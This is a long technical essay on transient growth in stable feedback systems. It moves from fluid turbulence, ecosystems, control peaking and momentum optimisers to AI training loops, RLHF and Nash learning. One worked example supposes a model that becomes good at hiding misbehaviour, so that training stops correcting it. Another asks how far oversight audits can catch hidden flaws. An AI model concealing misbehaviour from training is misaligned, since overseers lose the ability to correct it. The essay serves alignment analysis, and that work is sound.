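In *Transition in shear flows*, Waleffe (1995) argued that such models leave out most of the physics. In these models, nonlinear terms turn streaks back into vortices, but in a real flow the main nonlinear effect of growing streaks seems to be to weaken the speed differences that make them grow. The disturbances with the largest linear growth also don't vary along the flow, and all disturbances of that kind provably decay eventually.

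Waleffe thinks the important questions are whether the flow has another state that can sustain itself and which disturbances lead to it. Waleffe and colleagues had used simulations to isolate a cycle that sustains turbulence, in which vortices create streaks, the streaks become unstable and break down, and the breakdown renews the vortices. Below a critical Reynolds number, every disturbance dies out.

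The size of the smallest disturbance that causes turbulence provides a partial test of the two-variable model. In the model, doubling R makes this disturbance eight times smaller. *Low-dimensional models of subcritical transition to turbulence* (Baggett and Trefethen, 1997) cites simulations in which it becomes about 2.4 times smaller in Couette flow and 3.4 times smaller in channel flow, so the model greatly exaggerates how quickly the threshold falls. Waleffe points out that balancing nonlinear effects against viscosity, without any transient growth, already gives a factor of 2.

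Baggett and Trefethen compared models by five research groups, including Waleffe's, and found them more alike than the groups had recognised. All the models combine non-normal linear growth with nonlinear mixing. In Waleffe's cycle, the linear growth is the first step, in which vortices produce streaks. The other two steps are a specific proposal for how the mixing works.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism. The nonlinear terms conserve energy, so a disturbance gets its energy through linear growth, which also explains why streaks are so common. But linear growth cannot establish that a flow will become turbulent. *Transient growth in linearly stable Taylor–Couette flows* (Maretzke, Hof and Avila, 2013) found large growth between rotating cylinders even under conditions where researchers still debated whether turbulence occurs. Linear growth also does not identify the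 smallest disturbances that trigger turbulence. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023) notes that these can differ substantially in shape from those that grow most in the linear equations. For pipes, *Finite Amplitude Scaling in Transitional Pipe Flows* (2025) still describes the nature of the triggering disturbance as an open question.

### Ecosystems that get worse before they recover

Ecologists often measure stability by resilience, the rate at which an ecosystem returns to equilibrium in the long run. Neubert and Caswell proposed reactivity in 1997 to measure the early response, which can be very different. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) compares three systems with the same long-run return time. One never amplifies a disturbance. The other two have the same reactivity, 1.05, but different amplification envelopes, so resilience and reactivity together don't determine the course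 of recovery.

A predator–prey model shows how such growth can arise. The numbers here are invented. Let x and y be the surpluses of prey and predators over their equilibrium levels, in tonnes, with time in years:

x′ = −x − 2y

y′ = 0.2x

Predators affect prey more strongly than prey affect predators, partly because predators turn only a fraction of what they eat into their own biomass. Every disturbance eventually decays, but if wildlife managers release one extra tonne of predators, prey fall to 1.35 tonnes below equilibrium after 1.7 years, even though the predator surplus shrinks throughout. The reactivity is 0.53, and the combined deviation of the two populations grows to about 1.5 times its original size.

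As in the example loop, the amount of growth depends on the units. If each tonne of predators counted as 3.2 tonnes of prey, the reactivity would be zero, but the prey would still fall by 1.35 tonnes.

Theory suggests that reactivity is common in large ecosystems close to instability. *Bounds on transient instability for complex ecosystems* (2015) distinguishes stable non-reactive, stable reactive, and unstable communities. It notes that realistic ecosystem models usually have non-normal matrices.

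A simple random model shows why a community becomes reactive before it becomes unstable as interactions between species strengthen. Suppose each of many species limits its own growth at a rate of 1, and the effects of species on one another are independent random numbers with mean zero. Let q be the standard deviation of these effects times the square root of the number of species. By standard results on random matrices, the largest real part of any eigenvalue is about q − 1, and the reactivity is about 1.41q − 1. The community is therefore stable but reactive when q lies between 0.71 and 1. For this kind of reason, some ecologists have proposed reactivity as an early warning of population collapse. However, these results are about models and don't establish what share of real ecosystems is reactive.

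Reactivity also does not always lead to lasting change. In a model of soil bacteria, Diele and colleagues found that transient growth could turn an even distribution of bacteria into permanent patches, but only in a very small range of conditions near the boundary of instability. When strong amplification came with a quick return to equilibrium, no lasting patches formed. *A framework for studying transients in marine metapopulations* (2021) warns that studies of transients often overlook the limits of the linear approximation.

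### Faster correction can cause a larger excursion

Unlike ecologists, control engineers can often choose the eigenvalues of their systems, and large negative ones make errors vanish quickly. But in *Peaking and stabilization* (1989), Sussmann and Kokotovic write that the resulting trajectories generally "go far away before they go to zero", a behavior engineers call peaking.

The standard illustration is the double integrator, which describes an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly, such as a cart on a frictionless track. Let p be the cart's distance from its target and w its velocity:

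p′ = w

w′ = −a²p − 2aw

Both eigenvalues, which engineers call poles, are −a. If the cart starts at rest at p = 1, then

p = (1 + at)e^(−at)

w = −a²te^(−at).

The cart approaches its target steadily and never overshoots, but its speed peaks at a/e when t = 1/a. The peak is 3.7 for a = 10 and 37 for a = 100. The cart covers the same distance in each case, so it must move faster to arrive sooner.

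A high speed may be harmless in itself, but it can destabilise something connected to the cart. As an illustration, let z be a variable that obeys

z′ = −½(1 + w)z³.

When the cart is at rest, z returns to zero from any starting value. When w falls below −1, the bracket becomes negative and z grows instead. The equation has an exact solution. Since the rate of change of 1/z² is 1 + w, and w is the rate of change of p,

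1/z² = 1/z₀² + t + p − 1,

where z₀ is the starting value. If the right-hand side reaches zero, z becomes infinite. The table gives the outcome when z starts at 1.2.

| a | Time for the cart to cover half the distance | Peak speed | What happens to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.37 | falls steadily |
| 10 | 0.17 | 3.7 | rises to 2.4, then falls |
| 100 | 0.017 | 37 | becomes infinite at t = 0.025 |

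The controller with a = 100 is the best of the three by the usual test, but it is the only one that destabilizes the connected system, which would have been stable if the cart had stayed at rest.

The outcome depends on how strongly the connected system responds. Sussmann and Kokotovic showed in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems* (1991) that peaking does less damage if the nonlinear terms grow slowly enough. In the example, replacing z³ with z would keep z below 1.65 times its starting value for every a, because the speed peak narrows as it gets taller.

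Peaking also affects software that estimates quantities engineers cannot measure directly. According to Khalil and Praly (2013), Esfandiari and Khalil showed in 1992 how peaks in these estimates could combine with nonlinear effects to drive a system to infinity in finite time. Weaker correction doesn't always solve the problem. Sepulchre's *Slow peaking and low-gain designs for global stabilization of nonlinear systems* describes a slow form of peaking that also limits low-gain controllers.

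Engineers can instead design for a smaller transient peak. In *Minimizing Transients via the Kreiss System Norm*, Apkarian and Noll (2023) tune feedback to reduce transient growth and so enlarge the region from which a nonlinear system recovers. They report that minimising reactivity, which some fluid researchers had suggested as a way to prevent turbulence, did not reduce transients as hoped.

### What an AI loop would need

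Transient growth breaks a stability argument only if four conditions hold: the argument covers only long-run behavior, the coupling between variables amplifies deviations, a disturbance occurs in an amplified direction, and the resulting peak does harm or cannot be undone. The cases above show that each condition can fail while others hold.

| Condition | A case where it fails | What would establish it in an AI loop |
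|---|---|---|
| A promise only about the long run | The version of the cart example with z instead of z³, where a limit holds at all times | A convergence claim that sets no limit on the path |
| Amplifying coupling | Fluid heated from below, whose linear equations are normal | Evidence that a modest flaw can cause much larger misbehaviour before correction catches up |
| A disturbance in an amplified direction | Very careful pipe experiments, which keep such disturbances tiny | Evidence that flaws of this kind occur, and how large they are |
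| A peak that does harm or cannot be undone | The soil model under most conditions | Harm from intermediate models, or damage that later rounds cannot repair |

The second condition is the hardest to check. Fluid dynamicists know the equations of motion, so they can calculate the coupling, and a disturbance's energy is a natural measure of its size. Developers have no comparable equations for a training loop. They would have to estimate the coupling from the loop's behaviour and decide how much misbehaviour counts as equal to a given flaw in an overseer.

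In fluids, the nonlinear terms conserve energy and so cannot add any to a disturbance of laminar flow, which means its growth must come from the linear mechanism. No such law applies to misbehaviour in AI, so a model may become worse for several rounds because of a change in its data, a nonlinear effect or a new flaw, and then improve for unrelated reasons. A temporary decline in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of transient growth. Deliberately changing the coupling would give stronger evidence. If a developer halved an overseer's influence on training and the peak in misbehaviour roughly halved while the long-run rate of recovery stayed the same, the loop would be behaving as the linear theory predicts.

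## What different stability claims promise about the meantime

People call a feedback loop stable in at least six different senses, which differ greatly in how much they guarantee about round n.

| Claim | What it guarantees at round n |
|---|---|
| A fixed point exists | Nothing, unless the loop starts exactly there |
| The loop converges to the fixed point | Nothing for any particular n; the deviation is small from some unspecified round onwards |
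| The average over time converges | The average of the first n rounds is near its limit if n is large enough; nothing about round n itself |
| The fixed point has a basin of attraction | A state that started in the basin is still in it, if nothing else has disturbed it |
| Each step is a contraction | Any two paths are closer together than they were at the start, in a stated measure of distance |
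| Each step preserves an invariant | The property still holds, if it held at the start |

Of the six stability claims, only contraction and invariants require someone to state in advance a limit on the loop's path at every round. A loop can satisfy all six and still behave badly for a long time.

### True claims about bad paths

A proof that a fixed point exists does not show that the loop ever approaches it. For example, if misbehaviour doubles every round, zero is a fixed point because zero doubled is still zero, but misbehaviour that starts at 0.001 passes 1 in the tenth round.

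A loop that does converge can go arbitrarily far away first. Lorenzetti and Weiss (2026), in *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity*, discuss a system in continuous time with two variables:

x₁′ = x₁² − x₂²

x₂′ = 2x₁x₂

Its paths are circles through the origin, and every path returns to the origin except those that start exactly on the positive x₁ axis. From (0.1, 0.001), the state travels out to a distance of 10 before it comes back. From (0.1, 0.00001), it travels out to 1,000. The origin therefore attracts almost every path without being asymptotically stable, because no starting distance is small enough to guarantee that the state stays close. An attractor can be unstable even when it draws in every path, as in an example by Vinograd cited in *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020). In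 such cases, settling time depends on the starting state, and no single deadline works for all starting states. In linear loops, convergence from every starting state does imply asymptotic stability.

Some stability claims cover only the average over many rounds. Suppose developers retrain a content filter every round and it overcorrects each time, alternating between too strict by 5 and too lenient by 5. The average error after n rounds is at most 5/n, which tends to zero, but every version of the filter is wrong by 5. A guarantee about the average therefore helps a developer who deploys the average of all the versions, but not one who deploys the latest. Many results on learning in games, which the next section covers, concern averages.

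A state inside a basin of attraction can itself be unacceptable, and being in the basin does not protect it against a second disturbance. Lorenzetti and Weiss give the equation x′ = x³ − x, for which the basin of zero runs from −1 to 1. A state that starts at 0.99 returns to zero, but slowly at first, and is still at 0.93 after one unit of time. If a push of 0.02 had moved it to 1.01 at the start, it would have reached infinity after about two units of time.

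Contraction is much stronger. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, state that under a weak form of contraction, two paths are never further apart than when they started. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* adds that in ordinary distance, a stable linear system has no transient growth exactly when it contracts in this sense. The path can still be bad if the contraction is slow. If misbehaviour starts at 2 and is multiplied by 0.999 each round, it takes 693 rounds to fall to 1, which is about 29 years at 24 deployments a year. The path can also be bad if the distance measure used gives little weight to the variable that does the harm.

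Invariants have the same weakness. In the example loop, the property "the hidden flaw is at most 1" holds at every round if it holds at the start, while misbehaviour climbs to 4.10. A more useful invariant must also limit misbehaviour, for example "the flaw is at most 0.1 and misbehaviour is at most 1". In the worst case, one round turns these values into a flaw of 0.08 and misbehaviour of 0.8 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1, so the property still holds, and the same calculation applies to every later round. This guarantee does not extend to a loop that starts with a flaw of 0.3. An invariant by itself also never shows that anything improves, since a loop that changes nothing preserves every property.

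### When transient growth breaks an argument

Transient growth breaks a stability argument only if the argument covers just the long run, the coupling amplifies deviations, a disturbance occurs in an amplified direction, and the peak does harm or cannot be undone. Claims about existence, convergence or averages do not limit the peak. A claim about a basin of attraction limits the peak only if someone also shows that the basin contains no harmful states. Claims about contraction or invariants limit the peak unless the measure of contraction or the invariant property leaves out the harm.

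Testers can easily miss the disturbances that a system amplifies. MacTaggart (2018), in *The non-modal onset of the tearing instability*, calculates large transient growth in a sheet of electric current in a plasma, where magnetic field lines can break and rejoin. Earlier simulation studies had not reported any. MacTaggart points out that growth appears only if the initial disturbance has a suitable form, so those simulations may have started from the wrong ones. Similarly, if a developer disturbs a training loop and sees no growth, the coupling may still amplify other disturbances.

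A temporary problem can become permanent if its peak cannot be undone. Suppose that training in the example loop stops removing misbehaviour once it exceeds 1, perhaps because the model has become good at hiding it. The developers still remove a fifth of the overseer's flaw each round. If the model starts out behaving perfectly, a hidden flaw of size h produces a peak of 4.096h, so the loop recovers only if h is at most 1/4.096, or about 0.24. The table gives misbehaviour for a flaw just below this limit and one just above it.

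| Starting flaw | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 2.05 |

A flaw only 4% larger leaves the model permanently at twice the acceptable level. The fixed point is still asymptotically stable, and the eigenvalues near it are still 0.8. But its basin of attraction, which used to be the whole plane, now extends to 1 in the direction of visible misbehaviour and only 0.24 in the direction of the hidden flaw. If misbehaviour is already at 1, the loop can recover only from flaws of up to 0.1.

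A developer who mapped this basin by introducing misbehaviour and watching it fade would find a comfortable margin. They would discover the narrow direction only if they also introduced flaws into the overseer.

### Is the growth only a matter of measurement?

A serious objection to this way of thinking is that transient growth depends on how we measure distance. Kuang and Lin note that a stable linear system need not contract in ordinary distance, but that it always contracts in some weighted distance. With the right weights, every deviation shrinks all the time. Eigenvalues and convergence don't depend on the choice of measure, so transient growth looks more like a feature of how we measure distance than of the system.

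A Lyapunov function shows why suitable weights always exist. It is a number V, calculated from the state, that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The usual comparison is the energy of a pendulum with friction. For a stable linear loop, we can always define V as the sum of the squared sizes of the current deviation and every deviation that will follow from it. The sum is finite because the deviations eventually shrink geometrically. Each round removes the first term and leaves the rest, so V falls. The square root of V is a weighted distance, which in general also includes a term for the product of the variables.

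The literature on fluids and plasmas supports the objection. *Nonmodal amplitude equations* (2025) points out that how non-normal a system is depends, by definition, on the chosen inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. *Transient growth in Rayleigh-Bénard-Poiseuille/Couette convection* (2016) studies fluids that are both heated and sheared. For disturbances that do not vary along the flow, the equations that link vertical velocity and temperature are normal under exactly one weighting of temperature against velocity. In the simulations of *Resistive tearing* (2024), some disturbances that grew strongly in one measure grew much less, or not at all, when the measure was energy. *Transient growth and Counter-propagating Rossby Waves in a sloped Eady problem* (2026) states that the most amplified disturbance depends on both the measure and the chosen time window.

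For AI the objection is stronger still, because developers have no natural measure like energy to fall back on.

In the example loop, the weights are easy to find. Let the distance from the fixed point be the square root of

V = (wh)² + b²,

which counts the hidden flaw at w times its face value. Measured this way, the coupling is 2/w instead of 2. Every deviation shrinks in every round if the coupling is below 0.36, so w must exceed 2/0.36, or about 5.6. With any such weight the loop contracts at every step, including the steps in which misbehaviour is rising. The rise in b² is always smaller than the fall in (wh)².

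### Harm fixes the measure

The weighted distance V describes the loop correctly, but using it does not reduce the misbehaviour b, which is what harms people. Misbehaviour still rises from 0 to 4.10 and stays above the acceptable level for sixteen rounds. The weights change only how the start is described. A flaw of 1 with a perfectly behaved model used to count as a deviation of size 1 and now counts as one of size 5.6, so the distance no longer grows from its starting value.

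MacTaggart accepts that the size of transient growth depends on the measure, and concludes that the measure should have a clear physical meaning. In MacTaggart's study of plasmas, growth measured by energy still increased as electrical resistance fell. *Resistive tearing* also found some growth in energy, though less, even where no eigenvalue was unstable. For an AI loop, the equivalent of a physically meaningful measure is a measure of harm. Once a developer has decided how much misbehaviour is acceptable, the scale is fixed, and nobody can hide the peak by changing the measure's weights.

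The objection does show that growth in the combined size of a flaw and misbehaviour is not in itself evidence of danger. The useful questions are how large a flaw is likely to be and how much misbehaviour it would cause.

Weighted distances answer the second question well. Because the Lyapunov function V never rises, the state stays in the region where V is at most its starting value. MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*, a course text, uses this argument to prove stability in general, and *Lecture 13 Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019) notes that for a quadratic V in a linear system these regions are ellipsoids and each is invariant. In the example loop, b² never exceeds V, and V starts at w²h² if the model initially behaves perfectly, so misbehaviour can never exceed 5.6 times the starting flaw. The true peak is 4.10 times the flaw, so the bound is about a third too high, but it holds at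 every round and can be found without calculating the path.

The weight also shows how closely the developers must monitor the hidden flaw. To guarantee by this argument that misbehaviour stays below 1, they have to keep the flaw below 1/5.6, or about 0.18. If their audits can only detect flaws larger than 0.5, the contraction gives them no assurance, because they cannot calculate V or tell whether it started small. With a coupling of 2,000 instead of 2, the loop would still contract in a weighted distance, but the weight would be about 5,600. A large weight, like large transient growth, is therefore a sign that a small hidden flaw can lead to much greater misbehaviour.

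There are several ways to certify that misbehaviour stays below 1, and they differ in how much flaw they allow:

| Method | Weight on the flaw | Largest flaw it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the whole path | none | 0.24 |
| Weighted distance, √V | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Weighted sum, w\|h\| + \|b\| | 10 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is the most conservative of the three measures but the easiest to check in large systems. Kuang and Lin report that the number of operations needed to check a measure of this kind grows with the square of the number of variables, while methods based on squared distance need at least the cube. They also prove that in two-variable systems with two distinct patterns of deviation, no weighted sum contracts if the system oscillates faster than it decays. So although every stable linear system contracts in some weighted distance based on squares, some do not contract in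 any weighted sum.

*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) gives a similar bound for a wider class of systems. If a system contracts in a weighted distance, it can amplify a small deviation, measured in ordinary distance, by at most the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight on the squared terms. In the example loop, the weights are w² and 1, so the bound is again 5.6, and the actual largest amplification is 4.14.

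The weights also limit how long the bad stretch can last. *Contracting differential equations in weighted Banach spaces* (2022) shows that contraction in a weighted distance becomes contraction in ordinary distance after a delay. That delay is the logarithm of the same amplification bound, divided by the contraction rate. A heavier weight on the flaw raises the bound but also makes the weighted distance shrink faster. With a weight of 20, the example loop's weighted distance shrinks by at least 15% per round, and so by a factor of at least 20 over 19 rounds. This guarantees that from round 19 on, every deviation is smaller in ordinary distance than it was at the start, though the loop actually reaches that point after 17 rounds.

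### How a single score hides the growth

A linear model with one variable and constant coefficients cannot show transient growth in any units. Its rule is

d(next) = ad,

and it converges only if a lies between −1 and 1. But then every round makes the deviation smaller. There is no second variable for it to grow from, and a change of units multiplies the whole path by the same number. The same is true in continuous time, where d′ = −λd decays steadily for every positive λ.

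The assumption of constant coefficients matters because the deviation can grow before it shrinks if a varies from round to round, say from 3 in the first to 0.1 in the second. The same can happen to a score whose next value depends on its last two values, but that makes it a system with two variables.

Suppose someone summarises the example loop with a single misalignment score, h + b. A flaw of 1 with no misbehaviour and misbehaviour of 1 with no flaw both score 1, but one round later the first state scores 2.8 and the second 0.8. No fixed factor a can describe both, because the next score depends on how much of the current one comes from the flaw and how much from misbehaviour. Someone who estimated the factor late in the recovery, when little of the flaw remained, would get about 0.84 and wrongly conclude that misalignment falls by 16% a round from any starting point.

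A score can also fit a one-variable model perfectly and still mislead. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* gives an example in continuous time:

x₁′ = −2x₁

x₂′ = 3x₁ − x₂

Someone who watches only x₁ sees it decay as e⁻²ᵗ from every starting point, but the full state can still grow at first because its reactivity is about 0.08. In the example loop, the hidden flaw corresponds to x₁. A developer who tracked only the overseer's quality would see the flaw shrink by a fifth in every round, including the four rounds in which the model got worse.

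The argument that each round reduces a system's distance from alignment rests on two assumptions. The first is that a single number is enough to predict the next round. The second is that this number tracks harm, rather than a weighted mixture in which harm can rise while the total falls. The idea that corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, has a basin of attraction also raises the question of how to measure the distance between two minds.

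## Preference training and convergence to an equilibrium

Researchers have proved that transient growth occurs in some optimisers, the rules that adjust a neural network's parameters towards an objective. Alignment arguments mostly concern the objective. The claim is that training on human preferences settles at an equilibrium where the model behaves well. Transient growth in the optimiser does not show that behaviour gets worse on the way to that equilibrium, so the two need to be treated separately.

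### Momentum can carry a model away from the optimum

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction that most steeply reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. Momentum methods also repeat part of the previous move. The next position then depends on the last two positions, so even a problem with one parameter has a state with two variables.

*Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović, 2021) analyses two momentum methods, Polyak's heavy-ball method and Nesterov's accelerated method. It starts with quadratic problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped. The condition number κ is the bowl's largest curvature divided by its smallest. When κ is large, gradient descent is slow, because a step short enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the gentlest one. At κ = 1,000, even with the best step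 size, its error shrinks by only 0.2% per iteration in the long run, compared with 6% for the heavy-ball method at its best settings.

The price is a transient. If ρ is the factor by which the error eventually shrinks per iteration, the largest possible error after t iterations, relative to the starting error, is

√((t − 1)²ρ²ᵗ + t²ρ²ᵗ⁻²).

The starting error here combines the errors of the first two positions. The formula has the same form as the one for the example loop's misbehaviour, 2n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, because in both cases two patterns of deviation have merged into one. Here, this happens in one direction of the bowl. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the height of the peak and the time taken to reach it both grow as the square root of κ. The table gives their bounds for κ = 1,000.

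| Method | Largest error, relative to the start | Iteration of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 (no growth) | – |
| Heavy-ball | 7.5 to 9.0 | 16 or 17 |
| Nesterov | 13 to 15 | 27 or 28 |

The formula itself puts the heavy-ball peak at 8.25, at iteration 16.

These are worst cases, and they depend on the starting positions. Nesterov's method comes close to its worst case when the second position lies on the opposite side of the optimum from the first, which few people would choose. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that from a balanced start, where the two positions are the same, the method never gets further from the optimum of a quadratic problem than it was at the beginning. The heavy-ball method can move further away even from a balanced start. At κ = 1,000, if the initial error lies in the steepest direction, its distance from the optimum reaches 11.6 times the initial distance,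 and the loss rises to about 136 times its initial value before falling to zero.

Even for Nesterov's method, a balanced start does not protect against errors during the run. A noisy gradient disturbs only the newest position, which creates an imbalance. In the direction of lowest curvature, an error of 1 in a single update grows to about 10 over the next 26 iterations.

The bounds are looser for bowls that are not quadratic. With a standard choice of settings and κ = 1,000, the worst-case peak of Nesterov's method is between 15 and 55. Neural network losses are more complicated still, so none of these figures applies directly to them.

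Whether the peak matters depends on when someone uses the parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues are concerned with real-time systems that have time for only a few iterations, and with algorithms that run a few iterations at each of many stages. Someone who stops the heavy-ball method after 16 iterations may have worse parameters than they started with, but the peak does no harm if they run thousands of iterations and keep only the last set.

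### Do Adam's loss spikes come from transient growth?

Adam, the optimiser used to train many large models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Training runs with Adam sometimes show loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and then recovers, and transient growth is an obvious possible cause.

Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, proves part of the case. Let H be the matrix of the loss's curvatures, M the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors and η the learning rate. If the divisors change slowly and we ignore momentum, each step multiplies a small deviation by

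J = I − ηM⁻¹H.

This matrix is normal only if MH = HM, which generally requires H to be diagonal or all the divisors to be equal. The matrix for an Adam step is therefore almost always non-normal.

That result alone cannot explain a loss spike. Near a minimum, the loss at a deviation d is ½dᵀHd, which is half the squared length of H^(1/2)d. Each step multiplies H^(1/2)d by a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues as J. If those eigenvalues are all below 1 in absolute value, the loss falls at every step, even if the distance from the minimum grows for a while.

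Momentum removes this protection, and Adam uses momentum. Ghosh illustrates its effect with a one-parameter example in which the eigenvalues have size 0.95 but the deviation grows about fivefold in one step. Nearly all of that growth is in the velocity, which is measured in units that make it look large. If the parameter starts at 1 with no velocity, it moves to 0.1, −0.80, −0.89, −0.17 and then 0.63, and it never gets further from the optimum than it was at the start. In the main theorem, Ghosh also infers that growth is possible whenever an upper bound on it exceeds 1, but the bound can exceed 1 in a non-normal system where every deviation shrinks.

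Ghosh calls the link between transient growth and loss spikes a conjecture, and the small experiments give it mixed support. Ghosh trained a network with 241 parameters using gradient descent with momentum and tracked κ(V), a measure of how nearly parallel the patterns of deviation are. It ranged from 50 to 500 while the loss was spiking and from 10 to 30 afterwards. The largest eigenvalue stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout, so it gave no warning of the spikes, but the system was also never strictly stable. An older test based on curvature alone gave earlier warnings. In runs with Adam, κ(V) showed no clear pattern before spikes, because Adam's divisors changed too quickly for the analysis to apply.

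A rival explanation has better evidence. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, study spikes in which Adam crosses a stability threshold. While the gradients are small, the running average in Adam's divisor decays and the effective steps lengthen. Eventually the steps become too long for the curvature, and the loss jumps. The large gradients that follow raise the average, which shortens the steps again, and the loss recovers. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports similar behaviour on simple quadratics, where the loss falls steadily and then jumps, even at very small learning rates.

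Such a spike looks like transient growth but has a different remedy. Adam's settings β₁ and β₂ control how long past gradients and squared gradients, respectively, affect its updates. Tang and colleagues mapped where spikes occur in six small models and found them when squared gradients were averaged over too long a period relative to gradients. For one small transformer, their fitted boundary implies that at β₁ = 0.9, spikes occur when β₂ is above about 0.73, and a common choice is 0.999. Lowering β₂ would help against this kind of spike, whereas reducing non-normality might have no effect.

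*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists non-normal growth as one reason a transformer's eigenvalues may fail to predict whether training diverges. But the eigenvalues in that paper describe how signals change from one layer to the next, not how parameters change from one training step to the next.

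### The argument from preferences to good behaviour

Standard RLHF models preferences with scores, so it assumes that they are transitive, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Groups can violate this even when each member is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three styles of answer, from best to worst, as brief, detailed, friendly; another third as detailed, friendly, brief; and the rest as friendly, brief, detailed. Then two thirds prefer brief to detailed, two thirds detailed to friendly, and two thirds friendly to brief, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

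Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the scores and treats training as a game. The argument that it leads to good behaviour has five premises:

1. For every prompt and every pair of responses, there is a fixed probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one to the other.
2. These probabilities define a game between two models, each trying to give the preferred response. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other.
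3. Training converges to this equilibrium.
4. A model that wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival behaves acceptably.
5. The models that training produces along the way do no serious harm.

The theory of Nash learning assumes premise 1, derives premise 2 from a theorem of von Neumann, and tries to prove premise 3. Concluding that the process is safe also requires the last two premises. The argument for standard RLHF is the same, except that the model with the highest average score replaces the Nash equilibrium.

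In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. With the penalty, however, the guarantee that the model wins at least half of its comparisons holds only after adjusting for both models' penalties.

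### The average model and the deployed model

Premise 3 is ambiguous about what converges. Many learning algorithms guarantee average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the models so far approaches the equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the current model approaches it.

With the cyclic preferences above, the equilibrium without a penalty is to use each style a third of the time. Suppose training instead cycles through a model that always answers briefly, one that is always friendly, and one that always gives detail, in that order. The average of these models is the equilibrium, but each model loses two thirds of its comparisons against the one that replaces it.

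Classical convergence results mostly concern the average of the strategies over training. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that under many standard algorithms the strategies themselves can cycle or even become chaotic while their average converges. A developer could in principle deploy the average by choosing a past model at random for every response, but *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) notes that this requires storing and running every past model. Developers deploy a single model, so only last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies themselves converge, describes what users get.

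Even a last-iterate guarantee may cover only the final round. Cai, Luo and colleagues show that this weaker form can be met by running any algorithm whose average strategy converges for T − 1 rounds, then outputting that average at round T. The final strategy is close to equilibrium, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far the earlier ones are from it. They therefore ask for an any-time guarantee, a limit on the distance from equilibrium that holds at every round and tightens as training goes on.

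Convergence of the last iterate can also be extremely slow. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies a widely used algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights update. Its strategies are known to converge in games with only two options per player. But the paper constructs a family of such games, with a parameter δ, in which the players spend about 1/δ consecutive rounds far from equilibrium. These stretches grow without limit as δ shrinks, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proposes the same algorithm for preference training without a penalty, and its guarantee of fast convergence applies only after a burn-in phase.

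A developer would like to know when such a phase has ended. For a related algorithm in two-player games, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a test that can be applied to a single round of a run. If the round passes, steady convergence is guaranteed from then on. Of the paper's 240 random games, 163 had a suitable unique equilibrium, and the test confirmed convergence in all 163. The test requires knowing all of the game's payoffs, which nobody does for human preferences over text.

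### Rotation is different from transient growth

Cycling around an equilibrium, like any oscillation, can be mistaken for transient growth. A small model separates the two. Let x and y be two players' deviations from equilibrium. A penalty pulls each back at a rate of 0.2, x responds to y at speed 1, and y responds to x at speed s:

x′ = −0.2x − y

y′ = sx − 0.2y

If both players learn at the same speed (s = 1), the matrix is normal. The state then spirals inwards, and its size falls as e^(−0.2t) from any starting point. If y learns more slowly, the matrix is non-normal. The table shows the effects, including the peak of x after a disturbance that sets y to 1 and leaves x at 0.

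| Speed of y | Reactivity | Peak of x | Largest amplification of the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 1 (no growth) |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

All three systems are stable. In the top row, x rises from 0 to 0.75 purely by rotation. In the middle row, the slow player stays away from equilibrium long enough to push the fast one further from it than the original disturbance. When s is 0, the influence runs only one way, as in the example loop.

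One learning rate would normally scale both the slow player's response and its penalty, so the penalty might also act more slowly. At a speed of 0.1, slowing the penalty too would raise the reactivity to 0.35 and the peak of x to 1.99.

Nash learning usually takes the form of self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, so both sides learn at the same speed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) notes this about its own method. Repeated RLHF is more like the slow-player case, because the language model changes with every training step while the reward model may stay the same for weeks. If the theory of transient growth applies to preference training, it is more likely to apply to repeated RLHF than to self-play.

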